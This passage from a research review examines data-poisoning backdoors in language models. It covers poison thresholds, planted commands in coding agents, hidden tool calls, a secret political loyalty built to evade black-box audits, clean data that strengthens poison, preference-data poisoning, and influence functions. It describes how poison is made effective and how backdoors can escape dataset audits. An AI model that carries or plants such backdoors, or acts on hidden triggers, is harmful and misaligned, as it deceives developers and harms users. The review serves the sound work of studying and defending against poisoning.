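The five failures at 250 documents don't refute the constant count. Souly and colleagues claim that the number of documents needed for a given behavior hardly changes as the corpus grows, not that 250 is enough for every behavior. A constant threshold of 100,000 documents would also fit the five failures. The comparison with gibberish is also uneven, since 250 of these short documents hold only about 50,000 tokens, while the gibberish dose held 420,000. But 2,500 documents, the closest match to that dose in tokens, did almost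 nothing either. So the planted command needs more poison than gibberish, whether one counts documents or tokens.

The runs with 50,000 poisoned documents could in principle test whether count or share matters, because the count is fixed while the share falls from 0.07% to 0.01%. The smallest model did worst, although it should have done best if share decided the outcome, and about as well as the other two if count alone did. The model with 1.7 billion parameters also did better than the same model with ten times as many poisoned documents in a corpus two and a half times as large, where the best of three runs reached 9.4%. Neither count nor share can explain that difference, because the larger dose was also a larger share of its corpus, at 0.1% compared with 0.025%. A lucky seed could explain it, since three otherwise identical runs of the largest model at a 0.1% share ranged from 3.8% to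 20.0%. With that much variation, single runs can't show whether count or share decides the outcome.

These experiments also don't locate a threshold. For the most successful backdoor, the ordinary-text trigger at 4 billion parameters, the team tested only 250 and about 500,000 documents. The attack could begin to work anywhere in that 2,000-fold range. The team didn't test more amounts because of the computing time required. Pretraining one model of this size took four and a half days on 16 high-end processors, and each point on a curve would need several such models.

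### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

The content of the poisoned documents mattered as much as their number. In one version of the attack, the documents were transcripts of conversations in which the trigger appears and the assistant responds with the command. In the other, they were ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. All the results above are for the prose version. When poison made up 0.1% of tokens, the attack's success rate on the largest model with the ordinary-text trigger was 3.2% for transcripts and 92.7% for prose. With the rare string, it was 0.0% for transcripts and 10.5% for prose.

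Hu and colleagues explain this as the difference between a response pattern and a belief. A transcript teaches the model what to write at a certain point in a conversation. Clean post-training can overwrite that pattern because it includes many thousands of conversations in which the assistant writes something else at that point. A document that states a rule teaches something closer to knowledge about the world. The model learns to run commands in post-training, but nothing there contradicts that knowledge, so the model can still draw on it in a matching situation. The attacker also doesn't know the format of the finished agent's conversations. This puts transcripts at a disadvantage, because they have to use some other format, but it doesn't hurt prose documents.

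One result supports the idea that the models learned a general rule and did not simply memorize a list of file paths. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model produced the command for 92.0% of prompts with paths that had never appeared in the poison, and for 92.2% of prompts with paths that had.

However, the experiments don't show that post-training erased what the model had learned from the transcripts. With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model trained on transcripts scored 0.0% right after pretraining and 3.3% after supervised fine-tuning, so there was never a strong backdoor to erase. The model may have learned nothing from the transcripts that carries over to a new format. The prose was also more varied, with 50 document styles to the transcripts' 20, which could explain part of its advantage.

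A poison count means little without a description of the poison. Every published threshold is the number of documents that was enough for one team using the documents it wrote, so it is an upper limit on what a cleverer attacker would need. The limit for agents has already dropped once because someone wrote better documents.

### Fifty examples or a thousand

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat experiments at many poison counts, which gives more precise thresholds. Tan, Huang and Li (2025) report one of the lowest in *The 'Sure' Trap*. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request ending in a trigger word with a single word of agreement. The training data contained no harmful answers, and it included an equal number of harmful requests without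 the trigger, each answered with a refusal.

With 20 poisoned examples, the models were still learning the one-word reply, and with about 50 they gave it to nearly every triggered request. The size of the dataset and of the model made little difference. But an attacker would want a harmful answer, not just one word. The Llama models went on to write harmful text in 60 to 80% of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo stopped after the one-word reply, so its rate of harmful answers stayed near zero even with 400 poisoned examples. Its poisoning threshold therefore depends on whether the attack is counted as successful when the model agrees or only when it gives a harmful answer.

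The number of poisoned examples needed also changed with the surrounding data. When Tan and colleagues removed every harmful request from the training set and attached the trigger to harmless ones instead, the one-word reply took about 150 examples to become reliable. In that setup, the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers only about 20% of the time with the trigger, compared with about 5% without it.

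Other simple backdoors have similar or lower thresholds. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a backdoor in models fine-tuned as classifiers became reliable at 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and at 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. The fine-tuning trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged.

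Pallakonda and colleagues needed far more poisoned examples to plant a hidden tool call, an instruction that an agent sends to another program, in Qwen3-4B. They needed at least 750, and success was common only from about 1,000. Each poisoned conversation matched a clean one except for two additions: a trigger date in the agent's instructions and the malicious call. Of the 161 training runs, 63 met the team's standard of 90% attack success. Success followed the number of poisoned examples and not their share of the data, so the same rule seems to apply to the hidden call as to gibberish, but with a different number of examples required. However, the team tested only one model size and a fourfold range of clean data.

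The 90% criterion does not measure whether the agent avoids the malicious call when the trigger is absent, which also matters to an attacker. Of the 63 successful runs, only 38 produced agents that made the call in 2% or less of ordinary conversations. The rest had learned to make the call but not to limit it to conversations containing the trigger. A developer also could not tell from the training loss which agents had acquired the backdoor. The four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, but their final losses were within 0.007 of each other.

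### Complexity, survival and strictness

Three explanations for the spread are plausible. More complex behaviors may take more examples to learn. Backdoors planted in pretraining may need extra poison to survive post-training. Or the studies may use different thresholds for success.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tests the effect of complexity most directly, by planting two behaviors in the same model, Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters, using the same fine-tuning method. The simple behavior was to reply to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence. The complex one, called a secret loyalty, was to encourage users toward extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held extreme views in that direction. The loyalty has no fixed trigger or output, so the model's response has to depend on the content of each conversation.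 The fixed sentence went from rare to frequent between 640 and 832 training samples and reached 100% by 896. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of suitable conversations after training on all of the roughly 60,000 samples. Models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters also ended at 70%, so a larger model did not raise the rate.

The apparent difference is 67-fold. Lamerton and Roger attribute it to the complexity of the behavior, but part of it comes from how success is defined. In much of the 60,000-conversation file, the model should refuse because the politician is a different one or the user's views are not extreme. These examples make the loyalty selective. After about 1,024 samples, the fixed sentence also appeared in 21% of responses to inputs without the trigger, and this fell to 1% only by 16,000. If success also requires that the sentence not appear without the trigger, the simple backdoor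 needed up to 16,000 samples, and the difference could be as small as fourfold. The 60,000 figure is also the size of the file, not a measured minimum.

Output complexity can't fully explain the difference, because the planted command and the hidden tool call are both fixed strings that the model only has to reproduce. The other demands on the agent may make these backdoors harder to plant. The agent has to notice a trigger that looks like ordinary text, such as one date among many, and reproduce a long command exactly. For the hidden call, it also has to do the user's work correctly at the same time. Gibberish requires none of this, since any random text will do. Hu and colleagues point out that more flexible attacks, such as a coding agent that writes a vulnerability to suit each program it edits, remain untested. If complexity matters as these comparisons suggest, those attacks would need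 even more poison.

The need to survive post-training can't explain why the command planted by Hu and colleagues did worse than the earlier gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues, because both were tested in models that had finished post-training. The gibberish attack clearly worked with one million poisoned tokens in a corpus of 100 billion, while the planted command reached 0.8% with about ten million in a corpus of the same size. Post-training is the obvious difference only when the agents of Hu and colleagues are compared with the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues, which didn't include it.

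Post-training also did little visible damage to the planted command. In the largest model with the ordinary-text trigger, success was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning it had averaged 30.2%, with individual runs between 1.3% and 85.0%, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor measurable and may also have weakened it, but no experiment can separate the two effects as long as the test requires that format. The hidden tool call needed at least 750 examples even though the team tested it directly after the fine-tuning that planted it, so a threshold can be high without a later training stage that works against the backdoor.

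How strictly success is measured matters greatly within some studies, as GPT-3.5-turbo's one-word agreement shows. It does not explain why Hu and colleagues' agents needed so much poison, because one success in 32 tries is a lenient standard. On the stricter per-try measure, their results would look weaker, and the gap between them and the gibberish results would widen. For the hidden tool call, the exact cutoff for success probably matters little. In the setting with four seeds, three runs scored above 88% and one scored 23%, so any cutoff between those values would classify the runs the same way.

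The training recipe also affects how much poison a behavior needs, which limits what comparisons between studies can show. Lamerton and Roger needed some 900 samples to teach a model to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, while Tan and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned examples to teach one word of agreement, a behavior about as simple. Lamerton and Roger trained only a small adapter and added a penalty that kept the model close to its original behavior on ordinary chats, which may have made it slower to learn anything new. Differences of ten or twenty times between papers could therefore come from the recipe alone. The evidence favors complexity as the main reason some behaviors need more poison. Complexity here includes recognizing the trigger and staying quiet without it. How much more poison they need is uncertain, because the one comparison under matched training is consistent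 with anything from a fourfold to a 67-fold difference.

The table lists the thresholds and their criteria. Hu and colleagues do not define a threshold, so the table's criterion for the planted command is at least one success in 32 tries on half of the prompts.

| Behavior | Stage poisoned | Model sizes | Threshold | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output from a classifier | Fine-tuning | 1.5 billion; 7 billion | 23 examples; 15 or fewer | Attack works almost every time |
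| One word of agreement to a harmful request | Fine-tuning | 1 and 8 billion; GPT-3.5-turbo | About 50 examples | Given on nearly all triggered requests |
| The same, with only harmless requests in training | Fine-tuning | 1 billion; GPT-3.5-turbo | About 150 examples | Given on nearly all triggered requests |
| Harmful answer after the word of agreement | Fine-tuning | 1 and 8 billion | About 50 examples | Harmful text in 60 to 80% of cases |
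| Harmful answer after the word of agreement | Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5-turbo | Not reached with 400 examples | Any substantial rate of harmful text |
| Switch from English to German | Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 examples | Above 80% of triggered inputs |
| Gibberish | Pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion | Between 100 and 250 documents | Perplexity rises by more than 50, before post-training |
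| Fixed sentence in reply to a fixed phrase | Fine-tuning | 7 billion | 640 to 896 training samples | Close to 100% of triggered inputs |
| Hidden tool call | Fine-tuning | 4 billion | 750 to about 1,000 examples | At least 90% of triggered conversations |
| Secret loyalty to a politician | Fine-tuning | 1.5 to 32 billion | At most about 60,000 conversations | About 70% of suitable conversations |
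| Planted command, ordinary-text trigger | Pretraining | 4 billion | Between 250 and about 500,000 documents | Once in 32 tries on half of prompts, after post-training |
| Planted command, rare-string trigger | Pretraining | 0.6 to 4 billion | Not reached with about 500,000 documents | Once in 32 tries on half of prompts, after post-training |

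## When clean data weakens, ignores or strengthens the poison

Most of the thresholds in the table above are poison counts, which are useful only if the clean data makes little difference. Researchers have found three patterns. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, attack success depended on the poison count, and adding clean data had almost no effect. In other experiments, success depended on the poison's share of the data, so adding clean data weakened the attack. In a group of experiments from November 2026, adding clean data strengthened the attack, and the same poisoned examples did little or nothing on their own.

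These results are compatible because the effect of clean data depends largely on whether the poisoned examples have a feature that the clean ones lack, and on how similar the two are otherwise. A small regression can produce all three patterns.

### A worked example with two features

The following calculation is an illustration, not a model of a real attack. It uses ridge regression, which predicts a target from a weighted sum of input features and penalizes large weights. The target is 1 if an example shows the planted behavior and 0 if it doesn't. A task feature of size 3 represents what all the examples have in common, such as the kind of request and the format of the answer. A trigger feature has size 1 because the trigger is only a small part of a prompt.

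The n poisoned examples have both features and a target of 1. The m clean examples have only the task feature and a target of 0. If w is the weight on the task feature and v the weight on the trigger feature, ridge regression minimizes

n(1 − 3w − v)² + m(3w)² + λ(w² + v²)

The penalty λ is 50. It keeps the weights close to zero, much as light fine-tuning keeps a model close to its starting point.

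The algebra is simpler with b = 3w, the amount that the task feature contributes to the output. The penalty on w then becomes (λ/9)b². Setting the derivatives with respect to b and v to zero gives

(n + m + λ/9) b + n v = n

n b + (n + λ) v = n

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one leaves (m + λ/9) b = λv. Solving this for b and substituting it into the lower equation gives the trigger weight:

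v = 1 / (1 + λ/n + λ/(m + λ/9))

With 250 poisoned examples and no clean ones, λ/n is 0.2 and the last term is 9, so v = 1/10.2, or about 0.10. The task feature contributes 0.88. Both features are present in every example, so which of them goes with the behavior can't be determined from the data. The split between them depends on the penalty, which favors the larger feature because it needs a smaller weight for the same effect. An ordinary question that contains the trigger but is unrelated to the task therefore gets an output of only 0.10.

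With 10,000 clean examples, the last term shrinks to 0.005 and v rises to 0.83. The clean examples have the task feature but not the behavior, so the task feature can no longer account for the behavior in the regression.

| Clean examples | Poison share | Contribution of the task | Trigger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 250 | 50% | 0.14 | 0.72 |
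| 1,000 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 0.004 | 0.83 |

As m grows, the trigger weight approaches n/(n + λ), which is 250/300 or 0.833 here. This limit depends only on the poison count. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the poison share from 20% to 2.4% but barely changes the trigger weight. With only 25 poisoned examples, the limit would be 0.33, and no amount of clean data could raise it.

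Without the trigger feature, the result is very different. The regression has only b to fit, and the solution is

b = n / (n + m + λ/9)

With 250 poisoned and 10,000 clean examples, this is 0.024, almost exactly the poison share. Poisoned and clean examples now look identical but have different targets, so the best prediction is close to the average of those targets, and each additional clean example lowers it.

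Adding clean data strengthens the poison when the poisoned examples contain a trigger and the model has little clean data to compare it with. Once there is plenty, adding more hardly matters, and the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples. If nothing distinguishes the poisoned examples from clean ones, success depends on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues may have seen no strengthening because their Llama fine-tuning data always included refused harmful requests, which gave the model something to compare the trigger with.

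The regression leaves out much of how neural networks learn. Its features are given in advance, whereas a neural network has to learn to recognize a trigger. It fits all the data at once, so it has no batches, order or optimizer. The trigger weight also isn't an attack success rate, since a model's behavior can change abruptly as an internal signal grows. Finally, the formula implies that no number of poisoned examples alone could raise the trigger weight above 0.10, and some experiments contradict this.

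### Poison that needs clean data

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments in which clean data strengthened the poison. The title refers to homeopathy's false claim that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

In their main experiment, a teacher model wrote the poisoned data. The teacher, Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German, continued lists of numbers for users who gave a particular first name. The team kept only answers that were lists of integers, so no training example contained a German word. Such lists can still pass on a trait that they don't visibly express, an effect called subliminal learning. Qwen3-8B without the instruction wrote the clean lists for users with other names or no name. The team then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, and asked it everyday questions.

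A student trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German, even when the prompt contained the name. With 100,000 clean lists added to the same 5,000, the student answered in German on 72.0% of prompts with the name and on none without it. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar experiment with 15,000 poisoned lists.

Adding data also lengthens training, which could have explained the result. To check, the team trained students on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and the students still gave no German answers. Students trained on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones gave German answers at most 4.0% of the time. The team ran these checks only for the largest mixture.

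When the team fixed the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poison share, German answers rose from 0% with no poison to 58.7% at a 30% share, then fell to 0% when all the lists were poisoned. A second set of runs averaged 36.7% at the 30% share and peaked at a 35% share. The rise and fall is therefore well supported, but the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

The trigger was essential. When the team removed the names from all examples in nine versions of the experiment, the German answers disappeared in every one, including some in which the backdoor had worked more than 90% of the time.

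### A minimum count, and too much dilution

Clean data could not make up for too little poison. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect. The attack success rate at the end of training was 18.0% with 500 poisoned lists, 32.7% with 650, 70.0% with 1,500 and 72.0% with 5,000. The regression behaves the same way, because its limit n/(n + λ) is low when n is small.

Near this minimum, more clean data weakened the backdoor again. With 500 poisoned lists, the two runs at 25,000 clean lists peaked at 10% and 24%, while those at 200,000 peaked at 0% and 2%. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the peak stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 lists. The same attack can therefore show all three patterns, depending on the amounts of poisoned and clean data.

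The decline at 500 lists seems to be related to the number of poisoned lists per batch. It began when the average batch held fewer than one. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples produced no backdoor in any of nine runs, even though smaller batches mean more training steps. Batches of 256 produced a backdoor in two of three runs, with peaks of 24%.

This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis of Souly and colleagues that the number of gradient steps on poisoned data determines whether poisoning succeeds. Smaller batches spread the 500 lists over more steps, which should have helped. The requirement of one poisoned example per batch can't be general, because the gibberish backdoor worked with about a billion tokens between poisoned documents. One possible but untested explanation is that a list of numbers carries a much weaker signal than a page of gibberish,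 and that the signal gets lost among the clean examples unless several lists push the model in the same direction.

### Bird names and handwritten digits

Subliminal learning is unusual, so Clarke and colleagues also looked for the effect without it. In one experiment, each poisoned example paired a request for a bird species with an American bird name from an 1838 book, chosen because the name is no longer used. Earlier research had found that training on such names can make a model adopt a 19th-century persona on unrelated topics. The clean examples used names from the same book that are still current. The trigger was again a user's first name.

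With 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed the 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the rate to 71.9%, and Gemma-3-4b-it reached 77.3%. These rates are probably too high. Another language model scored the answers, and when the team checked 220 Gemma answers that the scoring model had marked as 19th-century, the main human rater agreed on only 55.5%. But lenient scoring can't easily explain the increase from 8.1% to 71.9%, since the same model scored both sets of answers.

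The other experiment used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The poison consisted of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The team then tested the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training, and the network misread 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised that rate to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%. The kind of clean data therefore mattered, not just the amount. Every run took the same number of training steps.

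In this experiment, the poison worked on its own, since adding the patch to a digit from 0 to 4 almost always produced a 7, with or without the clean images. The clean data made the backdoor spread to digits the attacker never poisoned. The language experiments also tested the trigger outside the training task, so they are evidence about how far a backdoor spreads. They don't show that the model learned nothing from the poison alone.

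The similarity between clean and poisoned data mattered throughout. The German backdoor disappeared when general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists. Replacing half of the lists lowered the backdoor's success rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers. For the birds, the most effective clean data was modern names for the same species.

### How well the regression explains the results

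Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with the same kind of regression as the one above. Their version has an additional number q, between 0 and 1, for how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. With a for the penalty on the task's contribution (λ/9 above) and c for the penalty on the trigger's (λ above), the share of the behavior that the student attributes to the trigger is

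L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm))

If q is 0, the clean data is unrelated and has no effect. If the total number of examples is fixed and large, L is highest when the poison share is √q/(1 + √q). This share is one half for perfectly matched data and lower otherwise. A peak at 30% would mean that q is about 0.18, which is surprisingly low for lists in an identical format. The formula predicts the shape of the curve better than its details.

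Measurements inside the network fit the explanation. The team compared the students' activations with the original model's and checked whether they had shifted in the same direction as when a model is told to answer in German. In a student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, activations shifted slightly in that direction on every prompt, with or without the name. In a student trained on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, they shifted six times as far on prompts with the name, but moved in an almost unrelated direction on other prompts.

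But the regression fails in several cases. Gemma learned the German backdoor from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000 of them, and with 200,000 the backdoor worked 100% of the time. The results also depended heavily on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Gemma never answered in German with plain gradient descent, but with AdamW, the usual choice for language models, it did so at peak rates of 88 to 98% on the same mixture.

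In one dataset, the poisoned examples had a strong effect on their own, and adding clean data protected ordinary prompts but left the backdoor about as strong or made it slightly stronger. The examples contained risky financial advice, which makes a model give harmful answers on many other topics. The untrained model gave such answers 4.8% of the time, and training on 1,500 of these examples without a trigger raised this to between 19% and 25%. Adding 30,000 ordinary examples brought it back to between 3.4% and 6.4%, the dilution that the regression predicts when there is no trigger. After training on 6,000 examples with a meaningless tag and the same 30,000 clean ones, the model gave harmful answers 39 to 44% of the time with the tag and at most 3.6% of the time without it.

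The evidence so far comes from small models and from data the researchers constructed. Apart from the digit classifier, nearly all the experiments trained only adapters. In most runs that updated all of Gemma's weights, the German backdoor appeared and later vanished. Nobody has tested whether clean data can strengthen poison in pretraining, where the corpus already contains ordinary text of almost every kind.

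### Poisoned preference data

An older result, usually stated as a share of poisoned data, comes from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). The paper studies an attacker who works as an annotator, comparing pairs of answers for preference training. The attacker adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. The goal is a universal backdoor, which makes the model comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger.

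In the training method they studied, the annotators' choices train a reward model, which scores answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to get high scores. The reward model was easy to poison. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, or 212 examples, the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy at preferring the safer answer on triggered prompts fell from 73% to about 42%. But the finished language model acquired the universal backdoor only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, or roughly 2,100 examples, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters.

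The dataset was the same size in every run, so we can't tell whether the 5% share or the count of 2,100 poisoned examples mattered. Rando and Tramèr found one hint that share matters more, but it doesn't separate the two either. At a 3% share, the attack worked if reinforcement learning went through the prompts twice, but less well than at 5% with a single pass, even though the model had encountered more poisoned prompts in total. However, the 5% run also had more distinct poisoned examples and a reward model trained on more poison.

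The poison share may matter more in reinforcement learning than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the attacker can't write the answers the model learns from. The model has to produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt before the reward model can reinforce it, and the share determines how often triggered prompts appear. The clean comparisons are also mostly about harmful requests, so they train the model against giving harmful answers. A backdoor limited to one harmful topic worked at a 3% share, as one would expect if broader backdoors are harder to plant.

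The training method also affects the threshold. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on comparisons between answers, without a reward model. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, planted a backdoor through DPO with 0.5% of the data, and they say that training with a reward model requires 4% or more. But what a model learns through DPO doesn't always carry over to new prompts. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports training two models with DPO on data in which 10% of the comparisons favored a negative stance toward AI. The models then preferred the attacker's answer on about 99% of the poisoned pairs, but they expressed the stance on only a limited share of new prompts. DPO trains a model to rank one answer above another, which doesn't necessarily make the preferred answer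 likely.

Attacks without a trigger are the clearest candidates for a rule based on the poison's share of the data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) shows theoretically that when an attacker adds comparisons to an existing dataset to impose an entire pattern of behavior, the number needed depends on the size of that dataset. A comment on the LessWrong post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* reports that clean data also weakened Phantom Transfer, an attack that changes a model's attitude to a chosen subject.

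### Damage to general quality

Poison can also make a model worse at everything, and this kind of damage does depend on the share. Halder and colleagues pretrained models with about 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poisoned conversations, in which the answers were either gibberish or French. They measured perplexity on clean text and compared each model with an unpoisoned one of the same size and training length. The relative increase Δ was approximately

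Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poison share and C and a are fitted constants. Doubling the share multiplies the damage by 2^a. The fitted exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and over the course of training.

A fractional exponent is surprising because smooth theories predict exactly 2. Suppose a model has one parameter, and x is its distance from the best value for clean data. Near that value, the clean loss is shaped like the bottom of a bowl and rises by (h/2)x², where h is the curvature. The poison adds a slope g, weighted by its share, so to leading order training minimizes

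(h/2)x² + εgx

The minimum is at x = −εg/h, so the parameter moves in proportion to the poison share ε. The clean loss rises by (h/2)x² = ε²g²/(2h), which is proportional to the square of the share. Halder and colleagues proved the same for any number of parameters, as long as the loss depends smoothly on the share and the clean loss curves upward in every direction at its minimum. The regression without a trigger also behaves this way. Its output on clean examples is roughly the poison share, so its squared error is roughly the share squared.

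If the exponent is really fractional, one of these assumptions must be false. Halder and colleagues suggest that the cause is data with heavy tails, where rare and extreme examples carry much of the information. Imagine a learner that limits the influence of anything beyond a cutoff τ. A low cutoff loses information from the clean data, which causes an error of about τ^(−β). A high cutoff lets the poison have more influence, which causes an error of about ετ^γ. The two are equal when τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the damage, which is the square of the error, is then proportional to

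ε^(2β/(β+γ))

This exponent is always below 2, and it equals 1 if β and γ are the same. A developer who filters out nine tenths of the poison would reduce the damage a hundredfold if the exponent were 2, but only tenfold if it were 1.

Language model training has no explicit cutoff of this kind. Halder and colleagues propose that the length of training acts as one, because a model learns slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. With longer training, the model learns more from the clean data, but the poison also has more time to move it in those directions. Their proposal requires a heavy tail of nearly flat directions, which they found in one 168-million-parameter model. The rest of the link to real training is a hypothesis.

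Simpler causes may contribute. If a model stops training before it reaches the minimum of the loss, the remaining slope adds damage in direct proportion to the poisoned share. The poisoned models also trained on less clean text, because they processed the same total number of tokens as the unpoisoned ones. By the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, this would also add damage roughly in proportion to the share when the share is small. Halder and colleagues argue that the slope can't account for the exponents of their larger models.

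Their theory also suggests how, in the same model, damage to general quality can depend on the poison's share of the data while a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples. When many clean examples contain a feature, they outweigh the poison that affects it, and the damage depends on the proportions. But a single poisoned example can dominate a feature that only a few clean examples contain. A rare trigger is the extreme case, because almost no clean example contains it.

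### Auditing datasets separately

Developers assemble training data from many sources and may check each source before combining them, for example by fine-tuning a small model on it and testing the result. Both datasets in Clarke and colleagues' German experiment would pass this check. A model fine-tuned on only the 5,000 poisoned lists answers in English, and so does a model fine-tuned on only the 100,000 clean ones. The backdoor appears after the developer combines the two datasets. Reading the lists wouldn't help either, since they contain only numbers.

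Testing a dataset in isolation can raise false alarms as well as miss poison. The 1,500 trigger-free examples of risky financial advice made a model noticeably harmful when it was trained on them alone, but had almost no effect when mixed with 30,000 ordinary examples.

Testing the final mixture avoids this problem, but the developer is again testing without knowing the trigger. The developer could instead do a trial run that combines each suspicious dataset with clean examples of the same kind. This might expose a hidden backdoor, but only if the test prompts contain the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that reveal where an example came from, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from different sources. This would eliminate a possible trigger, but they haven't tested it.

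This can happen without an attacker. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialized ones. If one specialized model has an unwanted trait, its subject area could become the trigger, with the other models' outputs as the clean data. Clarke and colleagues demonstrated a related accident with inoculation prompting, a safety technique that adds an instruction requesting bad behavior to the training examples that contain it. The model is supposed to associate the behavior with the instruction and behave well without it. They used examples in which an assistant exploits the way a task is graded. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the instruction, compared with 4.3% before training, so a safety test of that model would have found very little. When four fifths of the training examples were normal answers without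 the instruction, the rate was 15.7% under the instruction and 4.5% under a normal one. These are the highest rates reached during training, which may exaggerate the increase.

The same results make it harder to say which examples caused a backdoor. In the German experiment, removing either the 5,000 poisoned lists or the 100,000 clean lists eliminates the German answers.

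## What it means for influence to be sparse or diffuse

A developer who discovers a backdoor will want to know which training examples caused it. The influence of an example, or a group of examples, is how much the model's output would change if the developer added it to the training data or removed it. Influence is sparse if a small, identifiable set of examples accounts for most of a behavior, and diffuse if the behavior comes from small contributions by very many examples.

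The poisoning experiments seem to show both sparse and diffuse influence. A few hundred documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens can plant a backdoor, which suggests that influence is sparse across the corpus. Among the poisoned documents themselves, it looks diffuse when there are more than enough of them, because the model would still learn the backdoor if any one were removed from the training data.

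### Examples, directions and inputs

A backdoor can be sparse in three ways: it can come from few training examples, occupy few directions in the model's activations, or appear on few inputs. Activations are the thousands of numbers that each layer computes while processing text, and a direction is a pattern in those numbers. A backdoor can have any of these properties without the other two.

Suppose an attacker plants 50 unrelated answers, each triggered by a different everyday word, and five documents are enough for each answer. The whole backdoor then comes from 250 documents, but it activates on a large share of ordinary inputs. Because the answers are unrelated, there is also no reason to expect the model to store them in one direction.

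A backdoor can also appear on few inputs and have neither of the other properties. For example, an attacker could use one rare trigger and tens of thousands of poisoned conversations that teach a different response for each situation. Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty resembles this, with a training file of about 60,000 conversations.

The best evidence for a behavior with few directions, many examples and many inputs comes from emergent misalignment. This is the general harmfulness that a model acquires from narrow bad advice, such as the risky financial advice in the previous section. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that reproduced it with a single rank-one adapter, the simplest possible change to a weight matrix. In the paper's own experiments, removing a random fifth of the training data barely affected the behavior. Emergent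 misalignment has no trigger, but an attacker who tied it to an everyday word would have a backdoor of this kind.

We therefore can't infer from a low number of poisoned documents that a backdoor is easy to find inside the model, or from a single suspicious direction that only a few documents planted it.

### Influence as a counterfactual

The exact definition of influence compares two training runs. Let θ(D) be the parameters that result from training on the dataset D, S the examples in question, and f some measurement of the model, such as the log-probability of the planted output on a triggered prompt. The influence of S is

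f(θ(D)) − f(θ(D without S))

This is positive if the examples support the behavior. When S is a single example, researchers call it the leave-one-out effect.

Measuring this effect directly takes at least one extra training run per example, and chance differences between runs can hide it. *LoRIF* (2026) removed 50 sequences, one at a time, from a dataset of only 1,024 text sequences. Repeating the test with 50 random seeds to average out the chance differences took 2,550 training runs.

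Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect from a single trained model. They change the weight of an example slightly instead of removing it. Let N be the number of training examples and ℓ(z, θ) the loss on example z. Training with the changed weight minimizes

(1/N) × Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + ε × ℓ(z, θ)

With ε = 0, this is ordinary training, and with ε = −1/N, it is training without z. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero, and it must stay zero as ε changes. Differentiating that condition at ε = 0 gives

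H × dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Solving for dθ/dε shows how the parameters respond to the weight of z. Multiplying by the gradient of f and extrapolating to a full removal gives

influence of z ≈ −(1/N) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The last factor, ∇ℓ(z, θ), is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and training on z pushes the parameters in the opposite direction. The inverse curvature H⁻¹ rescales that push so that the parameters move far in directions where the loss is flat and only a little where it curves steeply, since moving in a steep direction would quickly raise the loss on the other data. The first factor, ∇f(θ), is the gradient of the output and shows how the behavior responds to the movement. An example has a large influence if it pushes the parameters in a direction that barely raises the loss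 on the other data but strongly affects the behavior.

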